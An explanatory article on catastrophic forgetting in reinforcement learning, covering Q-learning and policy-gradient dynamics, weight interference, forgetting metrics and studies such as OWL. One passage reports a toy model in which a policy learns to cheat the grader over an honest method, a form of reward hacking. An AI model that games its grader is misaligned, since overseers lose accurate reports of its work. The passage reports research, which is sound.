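# Catastrophic forgetting when a reinforcement learner is trained on conflicting behaviours in sequence

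## Reinforcement learning and what it means to forget

Catastrophic forgetting is the large, fast loss of a behaviour that a learning system had mastered, once its training moves on to something else. Researchers first described it in neural networks that memorised lists. It also affects reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. There, it is easy to see when later training rewards the opposite of what earlier training rewarded.

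For example, a robot arm with a camera might learn to open jars. Its trainers first reward it for turning the lid clockwise, and later only for turning it counter-clockwise. The new jars may have a different thread, or the trainers may have changed their minds, but if the jars look alike from outside, the two cases are the same to the robot. The robot soon becomes good at the new direction. If it then gets one of the old jars, it will very probably turn the lid the wrong way. Whether that counts as a failure depends on what the robot could have known, which we need a few definitions to state precisely.

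### What the robot receives, does and learns

Reinforcement learning runs as a loop. At each step the robot receives an *observation*, here a camera image, and chooses an *action*, such as a small clockwise twist of the gripper. The action changes the world, and the robot receives a *reward*, a single number that is 1 when the lid comes off and 0 otherwise. The *policy* is the rule for choosing an action given an observation. It is usually a neural network that outputs a probability for each available action. "The robot opens jars clockwise" means that, for images of jars, the policy puts most of its probability on the clockwise twist.

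An observation contains only part of the *state* of the world. For example, the camera cannot show the thread under a jar's lid, which determines which way the jar opens. Kevin Murphy's overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), gives the example of an image of a door that may match many places in a building, each of which may require a different action. This is called perceptual aliasing. A learner can partly compensate with memory, by stacking the last few camera frames or keeping a running summary of everything so far. Memory does not help if nothing the robot has received distinguishes the possible states.

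The lid comes off only after many twists, so the reward at any one step is a poor guide to whether that step was a good one. Learners therefore work with the *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, in which a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks the later ones:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 contributes 0.86 to the return if it is 15 steps ahead and 0.84 if it is 17 steps ahead, so opening the jar sooner is worth slightly more. The *value function* gives the return the robot can expect from a given state if it keeps following its current policy. A related function, Q(s, a), gives the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy after that. Both predict returns under a particular reward rule, so when the trainers switch directions, everything the robot has learned about the value of twisting a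 lid is immediately out of date.

### How training changes the policy

Q-learning keeps an estimate of Q for every action and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, with an occasional random choice so that the alternatives get a trial. After each step it compares its old estimate with a target: the reward it has just received, plus the discounted value of the best action available next. It then moves the estimate a fraction η of the way towards the target:

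$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Suppose the estimate for the final clockwise twist starts at 0 and η is 0.1. When the lid comes off, the reward is 1 and the episode ends, so the estimate rises to 0.1. A second success raises it to 0.19, and further successes move it towards 1. The estimates for earlier twists rise later, because each depends on the estimate for the next twist.

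Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The robot tries some actions, the algorithm computes their returns, and it shifts the network's weights to make actions with a better return than expected more probable and actions with a worse one less probable. Many versions also learn a value function to estimate the expected return.

These methods differ in the experience they can learn from. Q-learning is off-policy, so it can use experience from any source, including an older version of the policy or a human demonstration. It can therefore learn from a *replay buffer*, a store of past experience from which the learner keeps drawing random batches. DQN, the 2015 system that learned Atari games from small colour images, trained this way. Common policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO use *on-policy training*, which learns only from experience that the current policy has just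 produced. The distinction starts to matter when the trainers switch directions. An on-policy learner then gets no more rewarded clockwise turns to learn from, while a replay buffer keeps supplying old ones until newer experience replaces them.

How the robot stores its estimates or policy also matters. In a lookup table, each situation has its own entry, so updating one entry doesn't change the others. But a table is useless for camera images, because the robot almost never receives exactly the same image twice. A neural network can handle new images because it uses the same weights for all of them, so what it learns from one jar carries over to the next. Sharing weights also means that training on one image changes the output for others, which is called *interference*. Interference is helpful when two images require the same action and harmful when they don't.

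### Addition facts and nonsense syllables

Psychologists studied this kind of loss in people long before anyone looked for it in networks. In 1959 Barnes and Underwood had volunteers learn pairs of nonsense syllables and adjectives, such as *dax* with *regal* (the A–B list), and then learn the same syllables with new adjectives (the A–C list). The volunteers gradually forgot the first list as they learned the second. When they stopped improving on the second list, they could still produce more than half of the original adjectives.

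McCloskey and Cohen ran similar experiments on neural networks in 1989. They trained a network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one until it answered all of them correctly, and then on the 17 that involve a two. Its score on the ones fell from 100% to 20% after five trials on the twos, to 1% after ten, and to zero after fifteen. At the start of the second stage, the network even got worse at 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets with the same answers.

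McCloskey and Cohen also repeated the word-list experiment, with an extra input that marked which list applied. The network lost almost all of the A–B list before it got any of the A–C list right, and when prompted for a B word it tended to produce something close to the C word. They named the effect catastrophic interference, to distinguish it from the milder interference seen in people. They varied the size of the network and its learning rate, gave it extra practice on the first list and froze some of its weights, but none of these changes solved the problem satisfactorily. When they mixed the two lists together during training, the network learned both without trouble. This showed that it had enough capacity for both lists and that the forgetting came from training on them in sequence.

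Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, reported the same rapid loss in a family of memory models. The paper also reported that as the models learned more, their ability to tell studied items from new ones either declined or rose and fell.

Later work has somewhat weakened the contrast with people. Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, trained about 300 people and a matching set of simple networks on task A, then task B, and then retested them on A. The learners had to place plants on a dial, once for summer and once for winter, with a fixed angle between the two positions. Task B used new plants, and the angle either stayed the same or shifted by 30° or 180°. After a 30° shift, the networks applied the new angle to the old plants, so the new rule had completely overwritten the old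 one. After a 180° shift, they returned to the old angle without difficulty. People showed the same tendency, but much less strongly. The reversed rule did less harm because the networks built a separate representation for it, whereas they reused their existing representation for the similar rule. This was possible because the two tasks used different plants, so nothing in task B contradicted what the learners knew about the plants in task A.

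### When the second task conflicts with the first

Suppose that after the robot learns to open the clockwise jars, the trainers teach it to press light switches. The images are different, and pressing a switch doesn't require the robot to handle lids differently. One policy can do both, just as McCloskey and Cohen's network could hold both word lists, so if the robot gets worse at opening jars, the cause is how it learned.

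With the counter-clockwise jars, however, the two stages reward different actions for the same or nearly the same observation, which is a *conflict*. (Some papers confusingly call this "interference" too.) A *task signal* can resolve it. This is any input that indicates which behaviour is wanted now, such as a label, a goal or an instruction. For example, a red sticker on every jar that opens clockwise, or the word "clockwise" fed into the network along with the image, would make the two inputs different. One policy could again do both, at least in principle. But a signal doesn't guarantee that the network will keep both behaviours. The extra input in the word-list experiment was a task signal, and the network still overwrote the first list.

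Without a signal, the same image appears in both stages but requires opposite behaviour. A policy that acts on the current image alone has to respond to it in the same way both times, so it cannot be reliable at both tasks, whatever algorithm trained it. The robot therefore has to lose the clockwise habit to learn the counter-clockwise one, and it would be odd to call that a defect in the robot.

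Surveys divide the field along other lines. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) covers learners that meet tasks one after another. It sorts the research by what changes between tasks (the rewards, the way the world responds to actions, or both) and by whether the learner knows at test time which task it faces. *A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) separates task-aware from task-free training and lists conflicting goals among the things that make forgetting hard to prevent. These categories are useful, but a "change of reward" can mean a new action for a new situation or a reversed action for an old one, and one can only tell which by looking at what the learner observes in each stage.

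### Measuring the loss

The usual measure of forgetting is the drop in performance on the first task between the end of training on that task and the end of training on the second. Write $p_{i,j}$ for the success rate on task j after training on tasks 1 to i in order. With two tasks,

$$\text{forgetting} = p_{1,1} - p_{2,1}$$

Say the robot opens 95 of 100 clockwise jars at the end of the first stage. After the second stage it opens 93 of 100 counter-clockwise jars and only 5 of 100 clockwise ones. Forgetting is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90.

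The same quantity has several names. *Backward transfer* is the later score minus the earlier one, which is −0.90 here. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), a study of robot policies that learn tasks in sequence, reports *negative backward transfer*, for which 0 means no forgetting on average and lower is better. The robot would score +0.90 on that measure, which is a bad result even though the name might suggest otherwise.

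With more than two tasks, researchers average forgetting over the earlier ones, and small choices in the formula change the result. If performance on one old task has dropped by 0.40 and performance on another has improved by 0.10, the plain average is a loss of 0.15. The forgetting score that Pan and colleagues recommend counts an improvement as zero, so the average is 0.20. Some benchmarks measure the drop from the learner's best score. Wang and colleagues subtract the earlier score from the later one, so a loss of skill is positive if the score is an error rate and negative if it is a reward. Readers can compare forgetting figures from two papers only after checking both formulas.

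Average performance across all tasks is a poor measure of forgetting. The jar robot averages (0.05 + 0.93) / 2 = 0.49, and a robot that picked a direction at random for each jar would score about the same.

The size of the drop also does not show whether anything went wrong. A robot that forgot the jar task while learning to use light switches could also score 0.90, but its loss would have been avoidable. Some research, which Pan and colleagues call lifelong adaptation, tests the learner only on the newest task, so forgetting earlier tasks does not lower its score. The drop also measures only behaviour in a test. A network can fail the test completely and still relearn the old task much faster than it learned it the first time.

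*Loss of plasticity*, a network's declining ability to learn anything new after long training, is a separate problem from forgetting. *Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2024) notes that methods which maintain plasticity generally do not address forgetting. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that plasticity can decline even in an environment that never changes.

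## How reward for the opposite action erases a behaviour

The simplest learner that can lose a behaviour has one situation and two actions, say pressing a left lever or a right lever. In stage 1, pressing left earns a reward of 1 and pressing right earns 0. In stage 2 the rewards swap, and the learner gets no signal of the change. The two stages conflict, and the example is small enough to work through by hand.

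### A table with two entries

The first example is Q-learning, with a table that holds one estimate per lever and a learning rate of 0.1. Each pull ends the episode, so the target is the reward. By the end of a long stage 1, the estimates are 1 for left and 0 for right.

In stage 2 every pull of left gives a reward of 0, and each update reduces the estimate for left by 10%, to 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and so on. The learner still has to try right at least once before it can switch, because the estimate for left stays above 0 and the estimate for right is still 0. One try raises the estimate for right to 0.1, and the estimate for left falls below that after 22 pulls of left in total (0.9²¹ is 0.109 and 0.9²² is 0.098). A learner that tries right on every twentieth pull would switch on pull 24. After that it mostly pulls right, and the estimate for right climbs towards 1.

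The table now has a value near 1 for right and 0.098 for left. That 0.098 is the only trace of stage 1, when left was rewarded, and every exploratory pull of left shrinks it by another 10%. So a lookup table forgets too, even though it has no shared weights, because stage 2 overwrites the entries that stage 1 filled.

The length of stage 1 hardly affects how long it takes to undo the learning here. After 22 rewarded pulls, the estimate for left is 0.90, and undoing it takes 21 unrewarded pulls. After a thousand rewarded pulls, undoing it takes 22. The estimate stops growing once it matches the reward, whereas a policy's preference for an action can grow without limit.

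### A softmax policy

A policy-gradient learner stores a preference for each action, called a *logit* and written θ. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{\theta_a}}{\sum_b e^{\theta_b}}$$

Training moves each logit in the direction that raises the average reward, $J = \sum_b \pi(b)\,r(b)$. Raising the logit of action a makes a more probable and every other action less so. The exact effect on the probability of action b is $\pi(b)\,(1_{a=b} - \pi(a))$, where $1_{a=b}$ equals 1 if a and b are the same action and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by the rewards and summing gives

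$$\frac{d\theta_a}{dt} = \pi(a)\,r(a) - \pi(a)\sum_b \pi(b)\,r(b) = \pi(a)\,[\,r(a) - J\,]$$

The term in brackets is the action's *advantage*, the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average. Each logit therefore changes at a rate equal to the action's probability times its advantage.

For the levers in stage 2, let p be the probability of left. The average reward is 1 − p, so right has an advantage of p and left has one of −(1 − p). The two logits move at the same speed, p(1 − p), in opposite directions. Let z be the logit of left minus the logit of right, which is also the log-odds of left. Then

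$$\frac{dz}{dt} = -2p(1-p) = -\frac{1}{1+\cosh z}$$

With a learning rate of 1, the quantity z + sinh z thus falls by exactly 1 per unit of time. A policy that starts stage 2 at log-odds d gets back to even odds after

$$d + \sinh d$$

This comes to 6.6 time units from 90% left, about 54 from 99% and about 506 from 99.9%.

A firmly learned behaviour shifts slowly for two reasons, which *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) works out for a similar game. At 99% left, the policy chooses right only 1% of the time, so right's large advantage has little effect on learning. Left's disadvantage is also tiny, because its reward of 0 is only 0.01 below the average. Both effects weaken as right becomes more common. Left takes 47 of the 54 time units to drop to 90%, but going from 90% left to 90% right then takes only 13. At even odds, the probability changes more than 600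 times as fast as it did at 99% left. A plot of the learner's choices would show a long flat stretch, during which stage 2 seems to have no effect, followed by a sudden collapse.

The policy stores nothing about left except z. If stage 2 continues until the policy is at 99% right and the trainers then reward left again, getting back to even odds takes another 54 units. A policy that had never learned left would need exactly as long from the same point. (Real networks often relearn faster than this, because they have many more places in which traces of the old behaviour can survive.)

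Other learning rules shift a firm habit much sooner because they don't multiply by the action's probability in the same way. Hedge, a classic algorithm for repeated games, adds every action's reward to its logit, including the rewards of actions the learner hardly ever chooses. It therefore has to know what those actions would have paid. In supervised learning a teacher supplies the correct action every time, and the log-odds of left fall at a rate of 2p, which is fastest when the learner is most wrong. With a learning rate of 1, the times to even odds are:

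| Probability of left at the switch | Policy gradient | Hedge | Supervised learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.6 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 99% | 54 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| 99.9% | 506 | 6.9 | 4.0 |

Hedge's lead depends partly on how one compares the learners. Hedge also learns faster, so its log-odds would reach 500 after 500 time units of stage 1 and take another 500 units to undo. A policy-gradient learner that started stage 1 at even odds would also need 500 units to undo what it had learned. *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) reports this weakness in rock-paper-scissors with rules that changed every 3,000 iterations. Hedge slowed down markedly after a change because its accumulated values still favoured the old solution.

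### What sampling and a third action change

The figure of 54 time units applies to a learner that knows the exact gradient. A real learner has to estimate the gradient from the actions it tries. Suppose it chooses left 99% of the time, uses the true average reward as a baseline and has a learning rate of 1. A pull of left then changes each logit by 0.0001, and a pull of right changes each by 0.98. One pull of right would lower the probability of left from 99% to 93%, but the learner pulls right only once in every 100 pulls on average. With a smaller learning rate, it needs many pulls of right to make the same change, and its path is closer to the smooth curve.

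*An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (Garg, Tosatto and colleagues, 2021) calls such a policy saturated. In one test with three levers, a wrong lever started with a logit of 10 and the others with 0. After 1,000 steps the standard methods had learned nothing, even with the exact gradient. This is consistent with the two-lever formula, by which log-odds of 10 take about 11,000 time units to undo at a learning rate of 1.

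Garg and colleagues also created a conflict in two standard control problems by swapping the left and right actions halfway through training. One was Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley. With the settings that had worked best before the swap, the standard estimator never recovered, but a modified one did. They think the modified estimator's value estimate helped because it still predicted the old returns. Every action now did worse than predicted, and under the modified rule this pushed the policy back towards trying all the actions. The difference was smaller on the second problem, Acrobot. The standard learner's failure to recover shouldn't count as good memory, because the behaviour it kept no longer earned anything.

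With only two levers, the old behaviour is always the worse option in stage 2, so its logit can only fall. With three, the logit of a suboptimal action can also rise. In *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, Mei and Osband (2026) consider three actions with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and a policy that initially chooses them with probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%. The policy first moves towards the second-best action and then needs more than 7,000 updates to leave it. As long as the worst action is more than an eighth as probable as the best one, the average reward is below 0.9, so the second-best action has a positive advantage. It is also more probable than the best action, so its logit can grow faster. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) compared this start with one that gave the best action 5% and the second-best 1%, from which the policy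 was close to the optimum after 100 updates.

Adding a useless third action can slow a reversal. In a game that Hennes and colleagues studied, the opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest, and the learner wins by matching. With only heads and tails available, the policy-gradient learner's shortfall against the best fixed choice grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. When the learner could also forfeit a round, its shortfall grew in direct proportion to the number of rounds, while the Hedge algorithm's stayed constant.

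The update rule may explain this. During the first part of the game, heads has two losing alternatives, tails and forfeiting, so its advantage is twice what it would be with one. After the switch, no equally strong update acts against heads. Once heads is firmly learned, unlearning it takes about one and a half times as long as learning it did, so a learner that spent 40% of the game on heads returns to even odds only as the game ends.

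If stage 2 offered two equally good replacements for left, the one that was more probable at the end of stage 1 would replace it under exact gradients. Geodesic, a group that studies how the properties of AI models carry through reinforcement learning, built a toy model of this kind of competition in July 2026. It uses the same softmax rule with three actions, two of which earn equal reward. Those two always have identical advantages, so the more probable one gets the larger update, becomes more probable still and eventually takes over. Geodesic calls this a rich-get-richer dynamic.

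When the learner samples its actions, chance in the first few steps has a similar effect. Geodesic started many runs from the same policy, with the two good actions equally likely, and different runs ended up favouring different ones. The results varied less with larger batches and a lower learning rate.

Geodesic then made the rewards unequal, so that an honest way of doing a task succeeds 80% of the time and cheating the grader always works. In this model, a policy that starts out equally likely to do either learns to cheat. If cheating starts out rare enough, the policy learns the honest method first, but with enough further training it still moves to cheating, because cheating earns more reward on average.

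In Geodesic's last example, the model chooses between motives instead of actions. Two of the motives produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. Both earn the same reward in training, so the reward favours neither, and the one that starts ahead extends its lead and eventually dominates. Reversing the levers erases the preference for left only because the reward depends on which lever the learner pulls. Geodesic states that none of this proves that language models behave the same way. Geodesic's model also has only one task, so it can't show how training on one task affects another.

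### Shared weights

A table or a set of separate logits can lose a behaviour only in situations that the learner meets again in stage 2. A neural network can lose it elsewhere too. Suppose the network makes one update on an image x′. Its gradient at an image x is the list of how much the output for x would change with a small increase in each weight. Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, show that the output for x changes by roughly

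$$\Delta Q(x) \approx \eta \times \text{error}(x') \times \nabla Q(x)\cdot\nabla Q(x')$$

η is the learning rate, and the error is the target minus the current estimate. The last factor is the dot product of the two gradients, which measures how much the two outputs depend on the same weights. In a lookup table, this product is 1 for an entry with itself and 0 for two different entries, so the formula reduces to ordinary Q-learning. The formula ignores terms that grow with the square of the step, so it becomes unreliable when the learning rate is high.

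In a simplified version of the robot example, the network reduces each image to three numbers: whether there is a lid, the colour (positive for red, negative for green), and whether there is a dimmer switch. A jar with a red lid gives (1, 0.5, 0), a jar with a green lid gives (1, −0.5, 0), and a slightly reddish dimmer gives (0, 0.1, 1). The value of each action is a weighted sum of these numbers, with a separate set of weights for each action, so the gradient of an action's value with respect to its weights is the three numbers. In stage 1, twisting any of the three objects clockwise earns a reward of 1, and twisting it counter-clockwise earns 0.

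The trainers now use only green jars and reward counter-clockwise twists. The dot product of the red and green jars' feature vectors is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The first failed clockwise twist has an error of −1, so with a learning rate of 0.1 it lowers the estimated value of a clockwise twist by 0.125 for green jars and by 0.075 for red jars. By the end of the stage, the value of a clockwise twist on a red jar has dropped from 1 to 0.4, and the value of a counter-clockwise twist has risen from 0 to 0.6. The robot now turns red jars the wrong way, although it has not handled one since stage 1. The change in how it turns red jars takes only 14 failed clockwise twists and 14 successful counter-clockwise ones on green jars.

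If the trainers had reversed the dimmer instead, its dot product with the red jar would have been 0.05. The same first error would have lowered the value of a clockwise twist on a red jar by only 0.005, and that value would still have been 0.95 at the end of the stage.

The loss on red jars was avoidable, since the weights (0.5, 1, 0.9) would give a clockwise twist the correct value on red jars, green jars and dimmers. Training on green jars alone doesn't find these weights, because it stops as soon as the estimates for green jars are right, and the data include no red jars, so nothing corrects the new estimates for them.

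The overlap between the two jars is positive, and the harm comes from their opposite answers. *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (Bengio, Pineau and Precup, 2020) distinguishes function interference, which is the dot product above, from loss interference, which multiplies that dot product by the slope of the loss at each of the two examples. Loss interference is negative when a step that helps one example hurts the other. The 2022 thesis *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* also notes that two states can have similar values without an update to one having much effect on the other.

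There is some direct evidence that opposed gradients predict forgetting. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) reports training language models on questions they had got wrong, then retesting them on questions they had got right. Among the previously correct questions whose gradients pointed against the new training, it compares the most opposed third with the least opposed third. Most of the forgetting was in the most opposed third.

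The overlap also depends on how the network learned. Bengio and colleagues trained networks on three Atari games and measured how an update at one moment changed the error at nearby moments. The effect was more than ten times smaller with Q-learning than when a network learned to copy the values of an already trained one. They conclude that Q-learning networks tend to memorise, somewhat like lookup tables. Memorising should limit the damage from later training, but it also means less of what the robot learns from one jar carries over to the next.

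### Why reinforcement learning adds to the problem

A reinforcement learner produces its own training data, whereas a supervised learner's dataset stays the same however badly it performs. *Towards a practical measure of interference for reinforcement learning* (2020) lists three consequences. Successive observations resemble each other, so the network can overfit to its current situation. The mix of observations shifts as the policy changes. Methods such as Q-learning use their own estimates as targets, so the targets move too. When the value of the robot's final clockwise twist drops, the targets for the earlier twists drop as well, and the loss of value spreads backwards through the whole movement.

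The formula for overlap describes a single update. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (St-Arnaud, 2026) extends this kind of analysis to a whole sequence of Q-value updates in which both the data and the targets change. St-Arnaud derived an exact solution for very large networks and checked it on a simple grid world.

The changing policy matters most for a behaviour that is already fading. Once the robot turns red jars counter-clockwise 99% of the time, bringing back the old red jars restores clockwise turning only slowly, because the robot tries it about once in a hundred attempts and so rarely gets the reward for it. A supervised learner would receive the correct answer on every example, which is why the numbers in the last column of the table above are so small.

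*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) shows how this feedback combines with shared weights. The learner faces two situations, each with its own correct action. Each situation has its own weights, but the two share a bias towards one action, so a step that helps one always hurts the other somewhat. Both situations appear throughout training. Suppose the learner is right 5% of the time in the first and 30% of the time in the second. By the paper's equations, its success in the first will fall, even though the reward there has not changed, because the second produces more successes and hence larger updates. Once the learner has mastered the second situation, those updates fade and the first can recover, but by then the learner takes the correct action there so rarely that progress almost stops.

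Schaul and colleagues removed these plateaus either by giving each situation separate weights or by breaking the link between the policy and its training data, which they did by choosing training actions at random or by supplying the correct answers. Shared weights and policy-dependent data are each fairly harmless alone. Training in stages makes their combined effect worse, because stage 2 contains no examples of the first situation that could start a recovery. Experiments with game-playing agents and robots show such losses at full scale.

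### A test with tables and graphs

If the overlap between tasks determines the damage, their similarity might predict how much a learner forgets. Studies of supervised networks have found the most forgetting at intermediate similarity. In *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis posted in August 2026, Graham (2023) looked for a relationship between similarity and forgetting in tabular Q-learning.

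The learner had to cross a network of junctions from the westernmost point to the easternmost in as few steps as possible. It could go left, right or back at each junction, and received a reward of 1 at the goal. The outer part of the network was always the same, and a set of paths through the middle offered a shortcut. Graham trained each learner for 2,500 episodes on one network, then for 2,500 on an altered version, with a learning rate of 0.1, and retested it on the original. He ran 100 trials for each of three network sizes, with ten degrees of alteration. The junctions kept their labels, so both stages of training updated many of the same table entries.

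Forgetting varied widely. Most learners' routes changed little in length, but some changed by thousands of steps. In the two smaller sizes, average forgetting was high for the most similar pairs of networks, fell to about half that as the pairs became less similar, and rose again for very different pairs. The largest size showed no visible pattern. Graham found no statistically significant independent effect of similarity on forgetting, and suggests that similarity and complexity may act together.

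The study shows that large changes in performance can occur in a learner with no neural network. It is much weaker evidence that similarity doesn't matter, because few pairs were at the extremes, where the averages were highest. Graham also measured forgetting as the absolute change in the number of steps, so a learner that found a shorter route after stage 2 counted as having forgotten.

The test was noisy because the learner sampled its actions from a softmax of their values. With the study's discount factor of 0.9 and temperature of 0.1, a perfectly trained learner 20 steps from the goal would be only about 1.3 times as likely to step towards it as to turn back. Two tests of the same table could therefore give quite different step counts.

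The similarity score was also indirect. Graham wanted to count the connections that differed between two networks, but that took too much computation, so the score used distances and areas on the map instead. Distances and areas don't affect the learner. If a map is stretched without changing any connections, the two tasks are identical to the learner. Two maps can also look almost the same but differ at the one junction that leads to the shortcut, where the table would need to store opposite turns in a single entry.

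## Opposite actions for the same observation

A table entry can't store two opposite turns, and a neural network can't get around this either if both tasks give it exactly the same input. Suppose that half of the jars open clockwise and half counter-clockwise, that they all look alike, and that the robot gets one attempt at each. If its policy turns a jar clockwise with probability p, it opens a fraction p of the clockwise jars and 1 − p of the others. Its average success rate is

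$$\frac{p + (1-p)}{2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

for every value of p. Training can only change p, so a bigger network, a longer run or a better algorithm can move successes from one kind of jar to the other but can't add any. The robot that opened 93% of the counter-clockwise jars after stage 2 could not have opened more than 7% of the clockwise ones.

With a task signal, the policy can have a separate probability of turning clockwise for each task. It can open every jar by turning clockwise with probability 1 when the signal is "clockwise" and with probability 0 otherwise. In *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026), for example, the observation includes the task's goal item so that a single policy can act across tasks.

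A signal that appears on only some jars can raise the success rate in proportion to their share. If 60% of the jars have a sticker that shows the direction, and the network picks up the sticker from the image, the robot can open all of those and half of the rest, or 80% in total. The limit of one half also assumes equal numbers of each kind. If 80% of identical-looking jars open clockwise, the best the robot can do is always turn clockwise, which opens that 80% and fails on the rest. With more than two tasks that each require a different action for the same observation, the average success rate across tasks can't exceed one divided by the number of tasks.

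### Telling a conflict from forgetting

Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues (2018), in *Experience Replay for Continual Learning*, use driving to illustrate the difference between conflict, which they and some others call "interference", and forgetting. Learning to drive on the right may be difficult while also learning to drive on the left, because the two tasks are incompatible. Forgetting happens when someone learns to drive and then doesn't drive for a long time.

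Rolnick and colleagues also ran a test that separates the two. They took three tasks from DMLab, a set of simulated 3D environments, and trained networks on them in three ways, with the same total experience of each task. The scores are averages over the whole of training:

| Training | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate network for each task | 29.2 | 8.8 | 19.9 |
| One network, all tasks at once | 32.4 | 8.8 | 20.6 |
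| One network, tasks in turn | 18.0 | 5.0 | 10.9 |

One network trained on all three tasks at once could learn them as well as separate networks could, so the tasks did not conflict. The low scores in the last row come from the order of training. The jar robot would score low even if it trained on both kinds of jar at once, and no reordering of the data would raise its score.

A network that is too small can also cause a low score under simultaneous training. One could check for this by repeating the run with a task label, which removes the conflict without adding capacity.

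### A moved goal, two digits and a pendulum

*Same State, Different Task* (Kessler, Parker-Holder and colleagues, 2021) is the most direct study of conflict. It opens with a thought experiment about a grid of four rooms. The learner always starts in the same place, but the goal is in the room below in one task and in the room to the left in the other. The first observation doesn't reveal where the goal is. Moving down should therefore have a high value in one task and a low value in the other, but a function of the observation alone can give it only one value.

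Many benchmarks leave out cases where the same observation calls for opposite actions. In *The Effectiveness of World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Kessler, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2022) assume that no two tasks share a state, and note that this is a popular choice. This assumption doesn't fully exclude conflicts, because different states can produce the same observation.

The first experiment in *Same State, Different Task* uses images containing two handwritten digits, one at the top left and one at the bottom right. Task 1 is to name the first digit, and task 2 is to name the second. A network with a single output layer lost almost all of task 1 when it learned task 2, even with two established methods for reducing forgetting, one that protects important weights and one that stores old examples. The two digits in an image always differed, so no answer could be right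 for both tasks, and this network's accuracies on the two tasks could not add up to more than 100%. When each task had its own output layer, the network could do both. The networks were trained on the correct answers throughout, so a lack of exploration can't explain the loss.

In the second experiment, the learner controls an arm on a pivot. The usual task is to hold the arm upright, at 0°. Kessler and colleagues instead rewarded the learner for holding it at +90° and then at −90°, switching every 20,000 steps until it had trained on each target three times. The learner kept all 120,000 steps of experience in one replay buffer. It settled near 0°, which is wrong for both tasks.

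A short calculation suggests why. Suppose the penalty in each task is the square of the angle between the arm and the target. Averaged over the two tasks, an arm at angle θ receives

$$\frac{(\theta-90)^2 + (\theta+90)^2}{2} = \theta^2 + 8100$$

which is lowest at θ = 0. An arm at +90° would be perfect for one task, but its average penalty would be 16,200, twice as high. The learner had found the best single position for the mixture of rewards in its buffer, although neither task rewarded that position most. The jar robot has no halfway action to settle on. With equal data from both stages, its estimates for the two directions would both approach 0.5, and chance would decide which way it turned.

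### Separate heads

Kessler and colleagues' own method, OWL, gives each task a separate final layer, called a head. All tasks share the earlier layers, which turn an image into features. During training, the learner is given the task's identity and trains that task's head together with the shared layers. A penalty known as EWC limits changes to the shared weights that mattered for earlier tasks. The learner empties its replay buffer at each task switch so that it never trains one head on another task's rewards. Choosing a head works like a task signal, because the same image can lead to different actions depending on the head.

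They tested OWL on small mazes, each with one wall and a gap in it. The learner receives an image of only a small area around it, so its first observation can be identical in two mazes that require different routes. It trained on five mazes in turn for 750,000 steps each and went through the whole series three times. A second set replaced two of the mazes with ones that have a locked door and a key. The table gives the median success rate, with the lower and upper quartiles in brackets:

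| Method | Five single-wall mazes | Three single-wall mazes, two with doors |
|---|---|---|
| Shared replay, one head | 0.01 (0.00–0.61) | 0.00 (0.00–0.52) |
| OWL, told which maze it is in | 0.85 (0.72–0.97) | 0.60 (0.44–0.98) |
| OWL, choosing heads itself | 0.59 (0.48–0.75) | 0.63 (0.45–0.79) |
| OWL without EWC, told which maze | 0.45 (0.39–0.53) | 0.40 (0.30–0.48) |
| Full rehearsal | 0.99 (0.97–0.99) | 0.99 (0.98–1.00) |

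The median score of 0.01 understates how well shared replay worked. A policy that always solved one of the five mazes and never solved the others would have an average of 0.2 but a median of 0. The upper quartile of 0.61 is consistent with this kind of uneven performance, as is the finding that the shared-replay learner never solved some of the mazes.

Full rehearsal also keeps old experience, but it has a separate buffer and head for each maze, and it spends a quarter of its updates on mazes other than the current one. Its near-perfect score indicates that old data did no harm when each maze's data trained only its own head. The gap between this score and OWL's shows how much OWL still forgot. Separate heads resolved the conflict between actions, but training on one maze could still damage the shared features that another maze's head relied on. Without EWC to limit this damage, OWL's score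 fell from 0.85 to 0.45 even though it used the correct head.

### Inferring the task from reward

In the third row of the table, nobody told OWL which maze it was in. It chose a head with a *bandit* algorithm, named after the problem of finding the best of several slot machines by playing them. At test time the algorithm works as follows:

1. Every head starts with the same score, and so with the same probability.
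2. At each step, the algorithm draws a head at random according to these probabilities, and the learner takes the action which that head recommends.
3. The algorithm calculates the head's Q-learning error for that step, the gap between its estimate and the target.
4. It raises the head's score, by more if the error was small, and recalculates the probabilities.

In symbols, if head i has score $s_i$ and probability $p_i$, the update for the head it drew is

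$$s_i \leftarrow s_i + \frac{\eta}{p_i \times \text{error}_i}, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

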